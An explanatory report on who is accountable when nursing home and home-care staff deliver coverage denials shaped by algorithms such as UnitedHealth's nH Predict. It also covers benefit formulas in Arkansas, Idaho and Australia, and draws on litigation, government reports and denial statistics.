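# Accountability when clinical staff deliver denials of care they did not make and cannot explain

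## What does it mean to deliver a denial of care that a machine helped decide?

In March 2023 Judith Sullivan, 76, was recovering from major surgery in a Connecticut nursing home when her health insurer decided she was well enough to leave and it would no longer pay for her stay. She could walk only a few feet, with one physical therapist behind her and another next to her. She needed help with a colostomy bag and a fresh dressing on her surgical wound every day. "How could they make a decision like that without ever coming and seeing me?" she asked in KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*. In cases like hers, a nurse or social worker typically comes to the bedside with a form, tells the patient that coverage ends in two days, and asks for a signature.

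That staff member did not make the decision. Sullivan's own medical team disagreed with it and treated her for another 18 days, and the bill came to $10,406.36. According to her denial notice, a medical director at the insurer, UnitedHealthcare, had reviewed the case, but the notice did not include the doctor's name or specialty. NaviHealth, a company in the same corporate group, had also produced a report on her with nH Predict, a program that estimates from the records of similar patients how long someone will need care. NaviHealth says the program helps with discharge planning and plays no part in coverage decisions. Sullivan lost two appeals and then a hearing before an administrative law judge, so her case does not prove that the decision was wrong.

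In an automated denial, software makes or strongly shapes a decision to refuse, reduce or end care or coverage, whether or not a person signs it. The messenger is the staff member who tells the patient. It is hard to determine who is accountable because the messenger, whom the patient can see and question, usually knows the least about the decision and has the least power over it.

### Refusing payment and refusing care

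Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. Members can get it directly from the government (traditional Medicare) or join a Medicare Advantage plan, which a private insurer runs under contract with the government. More than half now choose a private plan. The government pays the insurer a fixed monthly sum for each member, however much care that member needs. The federal health department's inspector general has pointed out that this gives insurers a possible reason to refuse care.

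Insurers control what they pay for through utilization review, which checks whether care is necessary and covered, before or during treatment. Under prior authorization, the insurer must approve a treatment before the patient gets it. About 99% of Medicare Advantage members need prior authorization for at least some services, mostly expensive ones such as hospital stays, nursing facility stays and chemotherapy, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF. Insurers say the practice limits unnecessary care, which is a real problem. Charlene Harrington, an expert on nursing home payment, explained in KFF Health News' *Nursing Home Surprise* that nursing homes earn more the longer they keep people, so a facility that objects to an early end date has a financial interest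 too.

Formally, the insurer makes only a coverage decision about whether it will pay. The clinical decision about whether the patient needs the care stays with the people treating them. UnitedHealthcare relies on this distinction. Its spokesperson told KFF Health News that when a patient no longer meets the criteria for coverage, "that does not mean the member no longer requires care."

For most patients, a denial of coverage amounts to a denial of care because of what the care would cost them. Paula Christopherson was 97 and had spent 11 days in a Minnesota facility after a fall when UnitedHealthcare decided that she should go home. The facility told her she could pay several thousand dollars to stay, appeal, or leave. Patricia Maynard, who was in too much pain to walk after a hip replacement, faced the same choice in a Connecticut home where a shared room cost about $415 a day. Both women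 appealed and got their coverage back, but Maynard received another notice a few days later, and her lawyer said the cycle repeated ten more times. People who cannot risk the money tend to leave. LeadingAge's *New Year, New NOMNC and DENC Forms*, a briefing from an association of care providers, explains that patients who left before their appeal ended usually did so because they could not have paid if they lost. Until January 2025, Medicare Advantage patients who left early also lost their right to the fast appeal.

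Care can also stop while the patient is still in the facility. *Nursing Facility Resident Rights in Medicare Short Stay Rehabilitation* (2024), from Justice in Aging, a lawyers' group for older people, describes residents who get intensive physical therapy seven days a week until Medicare coverage ends and "the therapy just evaporates." The group advises residents not to accept this, because what a facility offers should not depend solely on what Medicare pays. The facility is therefore partly responsible when treatment stops because Medicare has stopped paying.

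### Who does what

In the past, one doctor might have examined a patient in the morning, judged her fit to go home by a personal rule of thumb, signed the discharge and told her. An automated denial can divide that work among five roles.

| Role | Usually knows | Can usually change |
|---|---|---|
| Tool builder: designs the software | The data, the design and how the tool performs on average | The model, for future patients |
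| Decision owner: the insurer or agency with power over the rule or tool | The criteria, the costs, the record of denials and appeals | The rule, the use of the tool and any single result |
| Signer: the licensed professional whose approval makes the denial formally valid | The file and the criteria, seldom the patient in person | The case in front of them, within the criteria |
| Messenger: tells the patient | The date coverage ends and how to appeal | How the patient hears the news, and nothing in the decision |
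| Treating clinician: looks after the patient | The patient's condition from day to day | The care plan and the evidence for an appeal, but not the payment |

In traditional Medicare, the professionals at the facility still decide when someone is safe to go home, the lawyer Eric Krupa told KFF Health News. "In Medicare Advantage, the plan decides," he said. Patients in both programmes receive the same form, the Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage. Under federal rules, the facility uses it to give notice of its own decision in traditional Medicare and of the plan's decision in Medicare Advantage, according to *Supporting Statement Part A Fast Appeals Notices* (2024) from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare.

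The same person or company can have more than one role. A therapist may treat a patient in the morning and hand her the form in the afternoon, and UnitedHealth Group owns both an insurer and a tool builder. An insurer can also hire another company to process requests for care. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* reports that naviHealth processed half of all requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility among the 19 Medicare Advantage insurers whose records it examined.

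The signer's role has a legal basis. The *Code of Federal Regulations* requires every Medicare Advantage insurer to employ a licensed physician as medical director, who is responsible for the clinical accuracy of all its decisions about medical necessity. UnitedHealthcare says that its medical directors or other clinical staff, "not technology tools", make every final decision to refuse care as unnecessary. These reviewers work for the insurer and usually do not examine the patient, as is common across the industry.

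A federal regulation, reproduced by FindLaw, requires the nursing home or home health agency to deliver written notice of the insurer's decision at least two days before covered services end. The patient signs to confirm that she has received the notice and can understand it. The notice must state the date coverage ends, the date she starts to owe money, and her rights to appeal and to ask for more detail. The regulation does not list the reasons for the decision among the required contents. CMS's *Notice Instructions for the Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage (NOMNC)* also requires the name, address and telephone number of whoever delivers the notice to appear above the title, so a patient may well see the nursing home's name at the top of a decision that the nursing home opposed.

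Delivering these notices is routine work. CMS estimates that care providers delivered about 21 million of them in 2023, across traditional Medicare and Medicare Advantage, and allows ten minutes of staff time for each, costed at a social worker's wage. Many presumably mark only the ordinary end of a course of treatment. CMS requires delivery by hand so that patients can ask questions, but in Medicare Advantage the person there to answer them works for an organisation that did not make the decision.

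### Four meanings of "responsible"

Arguments about these cases often go wrong because "responsible" can mean several things. Suppose an insurer ends a patient's coverage on the sixteenth day because software predicted a sixteen-day stay, and she goes home, falls and breaks a hip.

Responsibility can mean having caused the outcome. The team whose model predicted sixteen days for a patient like her contributed to the fall, whatever they intended. Responsibility can also mean having a duty that comes with a role, such as the nurse's duty to deliver the notice on time and check that the patient understood it. A third sense is answerability, which means owing reasons to the person affected. The insurer owes her an explanation of why it chose day sixteen and not day thirty. Responsibility can also mean being liable to blame or damages, and a court might order the insurer to pay for the harm.

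The duty to deliver a denial notice, the cost of a faulty one, and answerability for the decision do not have to fall on the same person. The notice regulation already separates the first two. The facility's staff must deliver the form, but if they deliver it late or leave something out, the insurer must keep paying until two days after the patient gets a valid one. Answerability is harder to separate because patients put their questions to whoever is in the room. The family may still blame a nurse who did everything her role required, a pattern that the researcher Madeleine Elish named the "moral crumple zone". If the nurse also thinks the decision is wrong, she may suffer moral distress, the strain of having to take part in it.

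### Why the messenger cannot explain

Sometimes nobody can explain an automated denial because the software is too complicated, as public discussion tends to assume. A model that weighs many features of a patient against millions of past records may produce a result that even its builders could not explain in a sentence.

Secrecy is a separate obstacle, because a company can understand its tool and still decline to describe it. The physician Dinerstein (2026) writes in *The AIgorithm That Said No* that the inner workings of nH Predict are proprietary, that there are no public statistics on its accuracy, and that UnitedHealth has refused requests from patients and doctors to see its output.

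A more mundane cause than either, and probably a more common one, is that somebody has the reasons but has not passed them on. Medicare has a second form, the Detailed Explanation of Non-Coverage, which sets out the specific grounds for ending services. CMS's *FFS & MA NOMNC/DENC* states that the patient gets it only if she appeals. CMS estimates that about 370,000 detailed explanations are issued a year, against 21 million basic notices, or fewer than two explanations for every hundred notices. So the nurse ordinarily has no explanation to hand over, and the patient has to contest the decision before she learns the grounds for it.

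Secrecy and silence would have the same effect without machine learning. When Ken Drost, an 87-year-old in Wisconsin, was recovering from hip surgery, his insurer moved to end his coverage after 16 days, the number naviHealth had predicted. If the insurer had taken that number from a printed table with one line for each operation, a therapist who had never seen the table could not have told him any more. A more interpretable model would therefore help only with the first obstacle. An insurer could remove the last one immediately by sending the detailed explanation with the notice.

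### How many denials, and how many mistakes

In 2024, the latest year with full national counts, Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests and denied 4.1 million of them (7.7%) in whole or in part, according to KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers partly or fully overturned 80.7% of those appealed.

For 2025, Medicare Advantage insurers had to publish their rates of denial and reversal, but not the counts behind them. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) covers the six largest insurers, which on average denied 12% of standard, non-urgent requests and reversed 67% of the denials that were appealed. These figures and the earlier ones cover different insurers and different kinds of request, so the difference between them is not evidence that denials rose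 or that appeals became harder to win.

The 80.7% is the share of appealed denials that insurers reversed, so it does not show how many of all denials were wrong. Out of every 1,000 denials in 2024, about 115 were appealed. Insurers reversed roughly 93 of those and upheld 22, and nobody reviewed the other 885 again. If every reversal corrected a mistake and all the remaining denials were sound, the error rate was about 9%. If the 885 were all mistakes as well, it was about 98%. Appeal figures alone are not enough to tell where in that range the true rate falls, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. Doctors presumably put their effort into the cases they expect to win, which would make appealed denials more likely to be wrong than the rest. But some patients with excellent cases are too ill to appeal or do not know that they can.

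Even the 93 are not conclusive evidence of error. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked paperwork that the doctor supplied later. Insurers also have an incentive to reverse their denials. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) explains that if a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and a loss there counts against the plan's public quality rating. An insurer that expects few appeals may find it cheapest to deny care widely and reverse the denials that are appealed. That would be a serious failing, but a different one from using a tool that gets most cases wrong.

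Checking the denials themselves, whether or not they were appealed, gives a better measure of error. Dinerstein cites an earlier finding by the inspector general that 13% of prior authorization denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules and should have been approved. He also warns against treating reversals on appeal as error rates, an easy mistake that he makes himself in a footnote comparing an 80% "error rate" for the algorithm with that 13%.

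The figures for nursing facility admissions, the category closest to Sullivan's case, look worse. For June 2024, the HHS Office of Inspector General found that insurers refused 12% of requests, that patients and providers appealed 18% of the refusals, and that insurers reversed 95% of those. The inspector general concluded that some patients had initially been refused care they needed, and missing paperwork alone can hardly explain such a high reversal rate. The other 82% of refusals were not appealed and so went unexamined. The office's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* reports that the reversal rate for inpatient rehabilitation, a more intensive kind of care, was 43% overall but ranged from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another. That range may reflect how insurers handle appeals as much as how well they make their initial decisions.

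Fast appeals are the closest available measure of how often staff tell patients already in a nursing home that their coverage is ending, which prior authorization figures do not count separately. According to CMS, Medicare Advantage members filed 322,379 fast appeals against these notices in 2023, while people in traditional Medicare, a slightly larger group, filed 47,376. The rate per person was about seven times as high in Medicare Advantage.

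None of these sources records how many of the denials involved software. According to KFF, a bill before Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act of 2025, would make Medicare Advantage plans report how many requests they approved or denied with the help of technology such as AI. Insurers don't yet have to publish these numbers, so there is no national figure for automated denials.

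## Who decides, who signs and who tells the patient in the nH Predict case?

Reporters, Senate investigators and a federal court have examined NaviHealth, a company that may produce automated denials. NaviHealth manages nursing home stays for Medicare Advantage insurers, and it drew up the nH Predict report on Judith Sullivan. UnitedHealth Group bought the company in 2020. It works for UnitedHealth's own insurer, UnitedHealthcare, and for competitors such as Humana.

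Dolores Millam, a UnitedHealthcare member, broke her leg in the summer of 2020 and entered a Wisconsin nursing home on 3 August. Her doctor had ordered her to stay off the leg for at least six weeks. The insurer's algorithm predicted that she would need 15 days, until about 18 August. A couple of days after that, at 4 p.m. on a Friday, she and her daughter, Holly Hennessy, received notice that UnitedHealthcare had stopped paying. Staff were still moving Millam with a hoist. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT reported her case in March 2023. Their article now appears in *Finalist*, The Pulitzer Prizes' page on their work.

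Hennessy told them she made about 100 phone calls to find out why this was happening and where her mother could go. "It's simply a process thing to them," she said of the people who answered. The first two appeals failed. At the second, an outside reviewer agreed with the insurer, finding no medical issue that called for daily skilled nursing. In November a judge disagreed, found that the insurer had given no good reason to stop paying for a patient who was still "a safety risk", and awarded Millam full coverage. By then Millam had gone home, after nearly three months and with a bill of almost $40,000. UnitedHealthcare declined to discuss the case, citing privacy rules.

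Payment stopped within days of the date the algorithm had predicted. This could be because the prediction caused the denial, or because it accurately forecast when the patient would stop qualifying. We would need to know how naviHealth's staff used the prediction to tell which.

### What nH Predict does

The program takes details such as a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function, finds similar people in a database of 6 million past patients, and uses their records to forecast what will happen to the patient. Ross and Herman describe the result as a six-page report of numbers and graphs, with an estimated length of stay and a target discharge date. UnitedHealth Group's court filing *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) lists further outputs, including how much function the patient should regain, how intensive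 the therapy will be, how much help she will need at home, her risk of going back to hospital, and where similar patients went when they left.

As a simplified example of the method, suppose the database has records of 500 women in their eighties who lived alone and broke a shoulder, and whose nursing home stays averaged 16.6 days. The program would predict 16.6 days for the next such woman. The decimal point makes the prediction look more precise than it is, since some of the 500 may have gone home after a week and others after two months.

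The average also measures how long people stayed, which may differ from how long they needed to. Some presumably left because they had recovered and others because their money or coverage ran out. Medicare instead covers a nursing facility stay if, among other conditions, the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and can in practice get it only as an inpatient there. A therapist can judge that on day 16 by examining the patient, and the average stay of 500 other women is at most a reason to do so.

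Such a forecast is still useful for planning. A coordinator who expects a patient to leave in about two weeks can arrange home care and order safety equipment in time. A naviHealth spokesperson told KFF Health News that the predicted stays "are estimates only". But the company's website promoted its technology to insurers as a way to "significantly reduce costs" from unnecessary care, and saving money was the original business idea. Tom Scully, a former head of the agency that runs Medicare, saw another firm's algorithm, bought the firm and founded naviHealth. He offered to manage patients' care for the first 60 to 90 days after they left hospital and to share the savings with insurers.

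Some nursing homes had billed Medicare for care that patients did not need or never got, so there was waste to cut. Scully told STAT that the concept was "totally correct" and that he did not believe the algorithms had restricted necessary care, but that he could not speak for what UnitedHealth had done since. Anyone else would find this hard to check without public figures on the tool's accuracy. The Food and Drug Administration evaluates AI models that doctors use to detect disease, but Ross and Herman found that it does not scrutinise tools that insurers use in deciding what to pay for.

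### Two thousand people who can approve, 122 who can deny

The fullest public account of who does what comes from a lawsuit that patients' families filed against UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023, now called Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth. Gene Lokken fractured his leg and ankle in 2022, and his family says that coverage of his nursing home care ended after about 19 days. All but one of the other plaintiffs describe stays that the insurer stopped covering within about 19 days, in one case after about 8. The exception is William Hull, whom the insurer allegedly denied any care of this kind. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days after a three-day hospital stay. The plaintiffs want to represent everyone whom UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage plans have denied benefits because of nH Predict since November 2019.

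In February 2026 UnitedHealth Group asked the court to limit the documents it had to hand over, and in doing so explained how naviHealth handles a patient who is already in a nursing home:

1. A care coordinator, who is a licensed professional such as a nurse or physical therapist, works with the patient and the facility. NaviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators. Roughly 1,500 of them handle continuing stays and 460 handle prior authorization.
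2. The coordinator sets a date for reviewing whether the patient still qualifies for coverage. nH Predict helps to set it.
3. The coordinator then collects the facility's records. She may approve more days but may not deny them. If she cannot establish that the stay is still medically necessary, she refers the case to a doctor.
4. A medical director, one of about 122 physicians, reviews the patient's clinical information and approves or denies coverage.
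5. If the answer is no, the nursing home gives the patient the notice.

UnitedHealth says the medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. New medical directors get eight to twelve weeks of training, part of it on those criteria. Coordinators have not used the tool for prior authorization since May 2023.

Even if all of this is true, the software could still affect who loses coverage by influencing how often patients are reviewed, because reviewers make mistakes. Suppose that at each review, reviewers wrongly cut off one in twenty of the patients who still qualify. Such a patient would have a 5% chance of losing coverage by mistake after one review and a 23% chance after five. If the program led coordinators to review patients more often, it would cause more wrongful denials even if no doctor ever saw its output. UnitedHealth says that coordinators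 make the final decision on the schedule, and it compares the reviews to the periodic assessments that Medicare requires in nursing homes.

The tool could also influence which patients coordinators refer to medical directors. The most useful missing figure here is how often the directors approve those cases. If they approve half, they are making real decisions, but if they deny nearly all of them, the coordinator effectively makes the decision by referring the patient, and can see the tool's prediction when doing so.

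Accounts also differ on what doctors and patients are told about the algorithm's findings. Christine Huberty, a lawyer who gives free help to Medicare patients in Wisconsin, told STAT that nobody communicates the algorithm's report to her clients and that she often finds it only after filing a legal complaint. NaviHealth says it routinely shares the findings, if not the report itself, with doctors and patients. Amanda Ford, who helps hospital patients in Massachusetts get into rehabilitation, described insurers' response: "They say, 'That's proprietary.'"

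### A medical director who cited 16.6 days

One record that Ross and Herman obtained is hard to reconcile with the claim that doctors ignore the prediction. Frances Walter, 85, was in a Wisconsin nursing home in June 2019 with a shattered left shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. nH Predict estimated she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited that estimate when asserting that she had recovered enough that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. Her insurer stopped paying on the seventeenth day.

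According to Walter's medical notes from that month, her pain was at the top of the scale, and she could not dress herself, go to the bathroom or push a walker without help. She spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, while she fought the denial. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

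The record shows that at least one signer had the prediction and thought it worth citing in support of a denial, though the doctor may not have relied on it. The record cannot show how UnitedHealthcare handled cases in later years, because Walter's insurer was Security Health Plan and UnitedHealth did not yet own naviHealth.

UnitedHealth says that medical directors have "never relied" on nH Predict to deny care in prior authorization reviews, which are about whether a patient may enter a facility. That statement doesn't cover patients already in one, as Walter was. For them, the filing describes how naviHealth works now. But UnitedHealth also denies, in general terms, that the tool ever replaced doctors' decisions.

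### The 1% target

STAT later reported on the coordinators, who do not sign denials. Internal documents showed that naviHealth's 2023 target was to keep patients' stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. Former employees said that coordinators who missed the target risked discipline and even dismissal, whether or not Medicare's rules justified the extra days. *Denied by AI*, the series' winning entry in the Online Journalism Awards, summarises the target and the pressure on staff.

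One per cent of a 16.6-day stay is about four hours. The target was an overall one, so long stays could offset short ones and not every patient had to leave within four hours of the forecast. But a single coordinator would have had little slack. If she looked after 20 patients with predicted stays of 15 days each, 1% of the total would be three days. One patient who needed an extra week would put her over the target unless others left early.

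A coordinator in that position cannot deny care, but she can stop approving it and send the file to a medical director. Each extra day she approves counts against her, while a referral does not. The target therefore puts pressure on her decisions to approve care, the one power the company says she has, before a doctor is involved. It also makes the tool's accuracy harder to judge, because if staff have to make stays match the forecast, the forecast will look accurate whatever the patients needed. If naviHealth then adds those stays to its database, they will affect later forecasts too.

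The plaintiffs in the Lokken case go further than STAT did, contending in *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) that the company does not permit employees to deviate from nH Predict and disciplines or dismisses those who do. UnitedHealth told STAT that the algorithm was only a guide, and UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the allegation. The company has also agreed to produce documents to show that medical directors' pay does not depend on how many requests they approve or deny. That evidence is relevant to the directors, who sign the denials, but much less so to the coordinators.

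The evidence for the target is stronger than the evidence for the discipline. STAT had company documents for the target but relied on former employees' accounts of the discipline. Those employees may well be right, and some described serious unease about their work, but nobody outside the company has yet published a personnel record that would confirm their accounts.

### What happened to denial rates

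In October 2024 the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on how Medicare Advantage insurers handle care after a hospital stay. The *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* cites the report's figures, according to which UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for such care rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. NaviHealth started reviewing requests for this care for UnitedHealthcare on 1 July 2019.

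A before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of this rise came from naviHealth's software, as the plaintiffs claim, and how much from its reviewers, because the two arrived together. Stricter reviewers could have produced the same rise without the software. The figures also cover care after hospital in general, including care in rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals. UnitedHealth Group says that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either, and points out that the Senate staff also examined other tools, including an automatic authorization model and a proposed program to flag denials that patients were likely to appeal.

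The 2019 baseline is also imperfect, because naviHealth had already started work for half of that year. If anything, this would hide part of the increase. The rates are for prior authorization, so they do not count decisions to end a stay the insurer had already approved, like those in Millam's and Walter's cases.

The Senate figures are good evidence that UnitedHealthcare became much stricter after it brought in naviHealth, but weak evidence that software was the reason. They also do not show how many of the added denials were wrong.

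### What the court ordered UnitedHealth to disclose

NaviHealth's internal records could show more about who made the decisions than any outside statistic. On 9 March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over many of those records (*Order*, 2026). An earlier ruling had left the plaintiffs with contract claims, which depend on whether UnitedHealthcare kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. Elkins did not rule on whether nH Predict made them instead, leaving that for later in the case.

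The two sides disputed whether UnitedHealth had to produce the coordinators' records. UnitedHealth argued that coordinators never deny coverage, so the way it measures their performance could not show how medical directors decide. It also said that disciplinary files are private and would be burdensome to search. Elkins refused to order disclosure of every naviHealth employee's disciplinary records, but she found that documents about the coordinators were "directly relevant". UnitedHealth must produce documents from November 2017 onward on the evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators, and of medical directors who make recommendations on this kind of care.

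UnitedHealth must also produce its training documents and its policies for nursing facility claims from January 2017, and identify everyone responsible for training staff to use nH Predict. Because the documents start in 2017, the plaintiffs can compare what staff were told before and after the tool arrived. For 300 members of the proposed class, UnitedHealth must give the names and contact details of the medical directors and coordinators involved in deciding to issue the notice ending coverage. The plaintiffs' lawyers can then ask those people what they looked at.

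The order also covers decisions by managers and designers. UnitedHealth must disclose documents on what nH Predict was for and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgment. It must also disclose documents on the savings in post-acute care that it projected when it bought naviHealth, and on how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool.

UnitedHealth does not have to hand over nH Predict's source code, data or rules, or the medical guidelines behind it, because Elkins was not persuaded that they were relevant to a contract claim. It also does not have to hand over its general figures on value and profit, or its policies for the types of hospital where it does not use the program.

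Losing the source code probably hurts the plaintiffs less than one might expect. The code might show how the program predicts 16.6 days for a broken shoulder, but not whether a manager told a coordinator to stick to that number. Without the code and the data, however, outsiders lose the best means of testing whether the predictions are accurate, or whether they are worse for some kinds of patient.

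UnitedHealth also told the court that managers' notes are not part of personnel files, so informal reprimands may not appear in them.

### The case since March 2026

UnitedHealth was due to produce the documents by 30 March. It said it could not collect nearly nine years of records in time, and Elkins gave it another month, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026) shows that in early May she granted a further extension, which the plaintiffs did not oppose. The documents go to the plaintiffs' lawyers, so the public will learn their contents mainly through later filings or a trial.

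Over the summer the parties argued about money. The plaintiffs say members overpaid for their insurance, because they would not have paid as much had they known nH Predict would replace the promised review of their claims. UnitedHealth wanted to use the filed-rate doctrine, which can bar damages claims over prices filed with a regulator. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) objected that the company had waited far too long to raise it. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026), Elkins let UnitedHealth add the defence on 1 September and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October for their expert evidence.

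In May, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify the class and set a trial-ready date of 6 December 2027. Those dates may have changed, since Elkins asked both sides in September to propose new ones and another scheduling order followed on 18 September. The 18 September order is the latest entry in Georgetown Law's list of major filings as of October 2026. The list includes no decision certifying a class and no trial verdict.

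### Who knew, who could act and who was in the room

The table sets out the company's and the plaintiffs' positions on a patient whose nursing home coverage naviHealth ended. "Agreed" marks points on which their accounts match.

| Role | Knew the reason? | Could change the result? | Faced the patient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers at naviHealth and UnitedHealthcare (decision owner) | **Disputed.** The plaintiffs say managers made the prediction decisive. The company says Medicare's criteria decided. | **Agreed.** Yes, they control how staff use the tool. | **Agreed.** No. |
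| Medical director (signer) | **Disputed.** The company says the director judged the patient's records independently. The plaintiffs say the prediction dictated the answer. | **Disputed.** The director had the formal power, but the plaintiffs say it was not a free choice. | **Agreed.** No, the director reviewed records. |
| Care coordinator | **Disputed.** The coordinator worked with the prediction, but the sides disagree on whether it was the reason. | **Disputed.** The coordinator could approve more days on paper. The plaintiffs say doing so risked discipline. | **Agreed.** Yes, during the stay. |
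| Nursing home staff (messenger) | **Disputed.** NaviHealth says it shares the tool's findings with doctors and patients. A patients' lawyer says it keeps them secret. | **Agreed.** No, they could only help with an appeal. | **Agreed.** Yes, with the notice in hand. |

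## Where else do staff pass on results they cannot change?

UnitedHealth says that doctors decide when nursing home coverage ends and that the nH Predict software only helps staff to plan. But in some public care programmes, the rules make the software's result the decision. A nurse or other assessor visits a person at home, asks questions and types in the answers. A formula converts the answers into hours of help or a sum of money, and the assessor has to work with the result.

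These assessors know more than the nursing home staff who hand over an insurer's form. They collected the facts themselves, so they are well placed to notice when a result looks wrong.

### Arkansas home care

In Arkansas, Medicaid pays for carers who help people with disabilities to wash, dress, eat and get out of bed at home. Until 2016, a state nurse visited each person and used her own judgment to set the weekly hours of care. The state's Department of Human Services then replaced that judgment with a formula. Nurses still visited and asked a long list of questions, but software used some of the answers to sort each person into a tier with a fixed number of hours.

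In 2018, Colin Lecher reported in The Verge that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. A nurse could tell someone like Dobbs the new number and how to appeal, but not which answers had produced it, because the nurse saw only the computer's inputs and output. Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid of Arkansas, who represented people whose hours fell, has described nurses telling his clients simply that the computer had done it.

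If one tier gives 40 hours of care a week and the next gives 32, a single different answer on the assessment can reduce someone's care by eight hours a week. A nurse who does not know which answers affect the tier cannot know which ones to check twice. De Liban found an assessment that recorded no foot problems for a client who was an amputee.

He sued, and the litigation exposed software mistakes that no nurse could have caught. A nurse could have recorded everything about an affected client correctly and still delivered the wrong number of hours. The vendor had used a version of the formula that did not properly account for diabetes. The software also handled cerebral palsy wrongly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong hours, mostly too few.

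In May 2018 a county judge, Wendell Griffen, barred Arkansas from using the formula because the department had not given the public proper notice of the change. He did not decide whether a formula may set someone's hours at all. The state brought in a different assessment system the following year.

### Idaho's secret formula

Idaho used a formula to set annual Medicaid budgets for the care of adults with developmental disabilities. An assessor recorded each person's needs, and the formula calculated the budget from that record. When many budgets fell sharply in 2011, families asked why, and the state replied that the formula was a trade secret.

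The American Civil Liberties Union's Idaho branch sued in 2012, in K.W. v. Armstrong. The US Constitution requires a state to follow a fair procedure, known as due process, before it takes away a benefit someone is entitled to. Idaho offered hearings, but a person can hardly show that her budget is wrong if the state will not tell her how it calculated the figure, so the secrecy became a constitutional problem.

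After the court made Idaho disclose the formula, the plaintiffs' experts could examine it. It was simple enough to run in a spreadsheet. The problem was the data. The state had thrown out about two thirds of its historical records as incomplete or implausible and built the formula on the rest. In 2016, federal judge Lynn Winmill held that the formula was so unreliable that it deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily. The state settled the following year and agreed to develop a new formula.

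So secrecy had hidden a weak formula from the people best able to find its faults. An assessor in Idaho could not have explained a budget even if she had wanted to, and her employer could not have explained it well.

### Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool

On 1 November 2025 Australia launched Support at Home, a national programme that pays for older people's care at home. An assessor visits or telephones each applicant and fills in a questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool. A classification algorithm then assigns the person to one of eight funding levels for ongoing help, or finds them ineligible, and a separate algorithm sets their priority for receiving it. An assessment delegate, the signer in this system, then formally makes the decision. The government awarded the assessors' employers five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion in total, according to the national audit office's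 *Aged care single assessment system*.

Neither the assessor nor the delegate can change the funding level. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), released under freedom of information law, include officials' talking points for calls to assessment organisations just before the launch. According to these, if an assessor plans to recommend ongoing home support, the algorithm's result "must be accepted by the assessor". The software still has an override function, but staff may use it only to recommend something else, such as end-of-life care, a short restorative programme or residential care. The department said it would monitor overrides and raise improper ones with the organisations when managing their contracts, although it promised to be "supportive and educational" while everyone adjusted.

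The officials prepared answers to the objections they expected. If asked how anyone would know that the algorithm was right once assessors could no longer use clinical judgment, staff were to reply that it was based on data from more than 22,000 assessments and that the department would keep reviewing it.

That evidence is weaker than it sounds. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the data from a 2023 trial, mainly to judge whether they were good enough to build a system that would run alongside funding assessments. Its reviewers thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it determine anyone's funding. They counted the department's option of keeping a human decision-maker as an important limit on their opinion, and did not examine whether the tool was good enough to use without one. The department later removed that human discretion and kept citing the 22,000 assessments.

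Many assessors had expected to keep the power to override the tool. HelloCare (2025), an Australian aged care news site, reported that a departmental guide from May 2025 said assessors could accept or adjust the tool's results. But The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that officials told a Senate inquiry the government had decided before the 2024–25 budget to remove the override. If so, the guide was issued about a year after that decision.

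After the launch, an anonymous assessor and an anonymous delegate said in HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn't replace assessors* (2026) that they could not override the tool, though they had been told in training that they could. Lynda Henderson, a consultant who served on the working group that helped design the tool, called the result a fundamental betrayal of what the group had intended (HelloCare, 2026). The department's own instructions support the workers' main point, though two anonymous accounts cannot represent a national workforce.

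### What is left for the assessor to decide

At the Senate hearing, the independent senator David Pocock asked what the delegates were for if they could not change the result. Julia Atkinson, a senior official in the department, replied that they checked that staff had filled in the tool properly. She said the assessor's decision is "to run the algorithm" and to confirm that its picture of the person is accurate.

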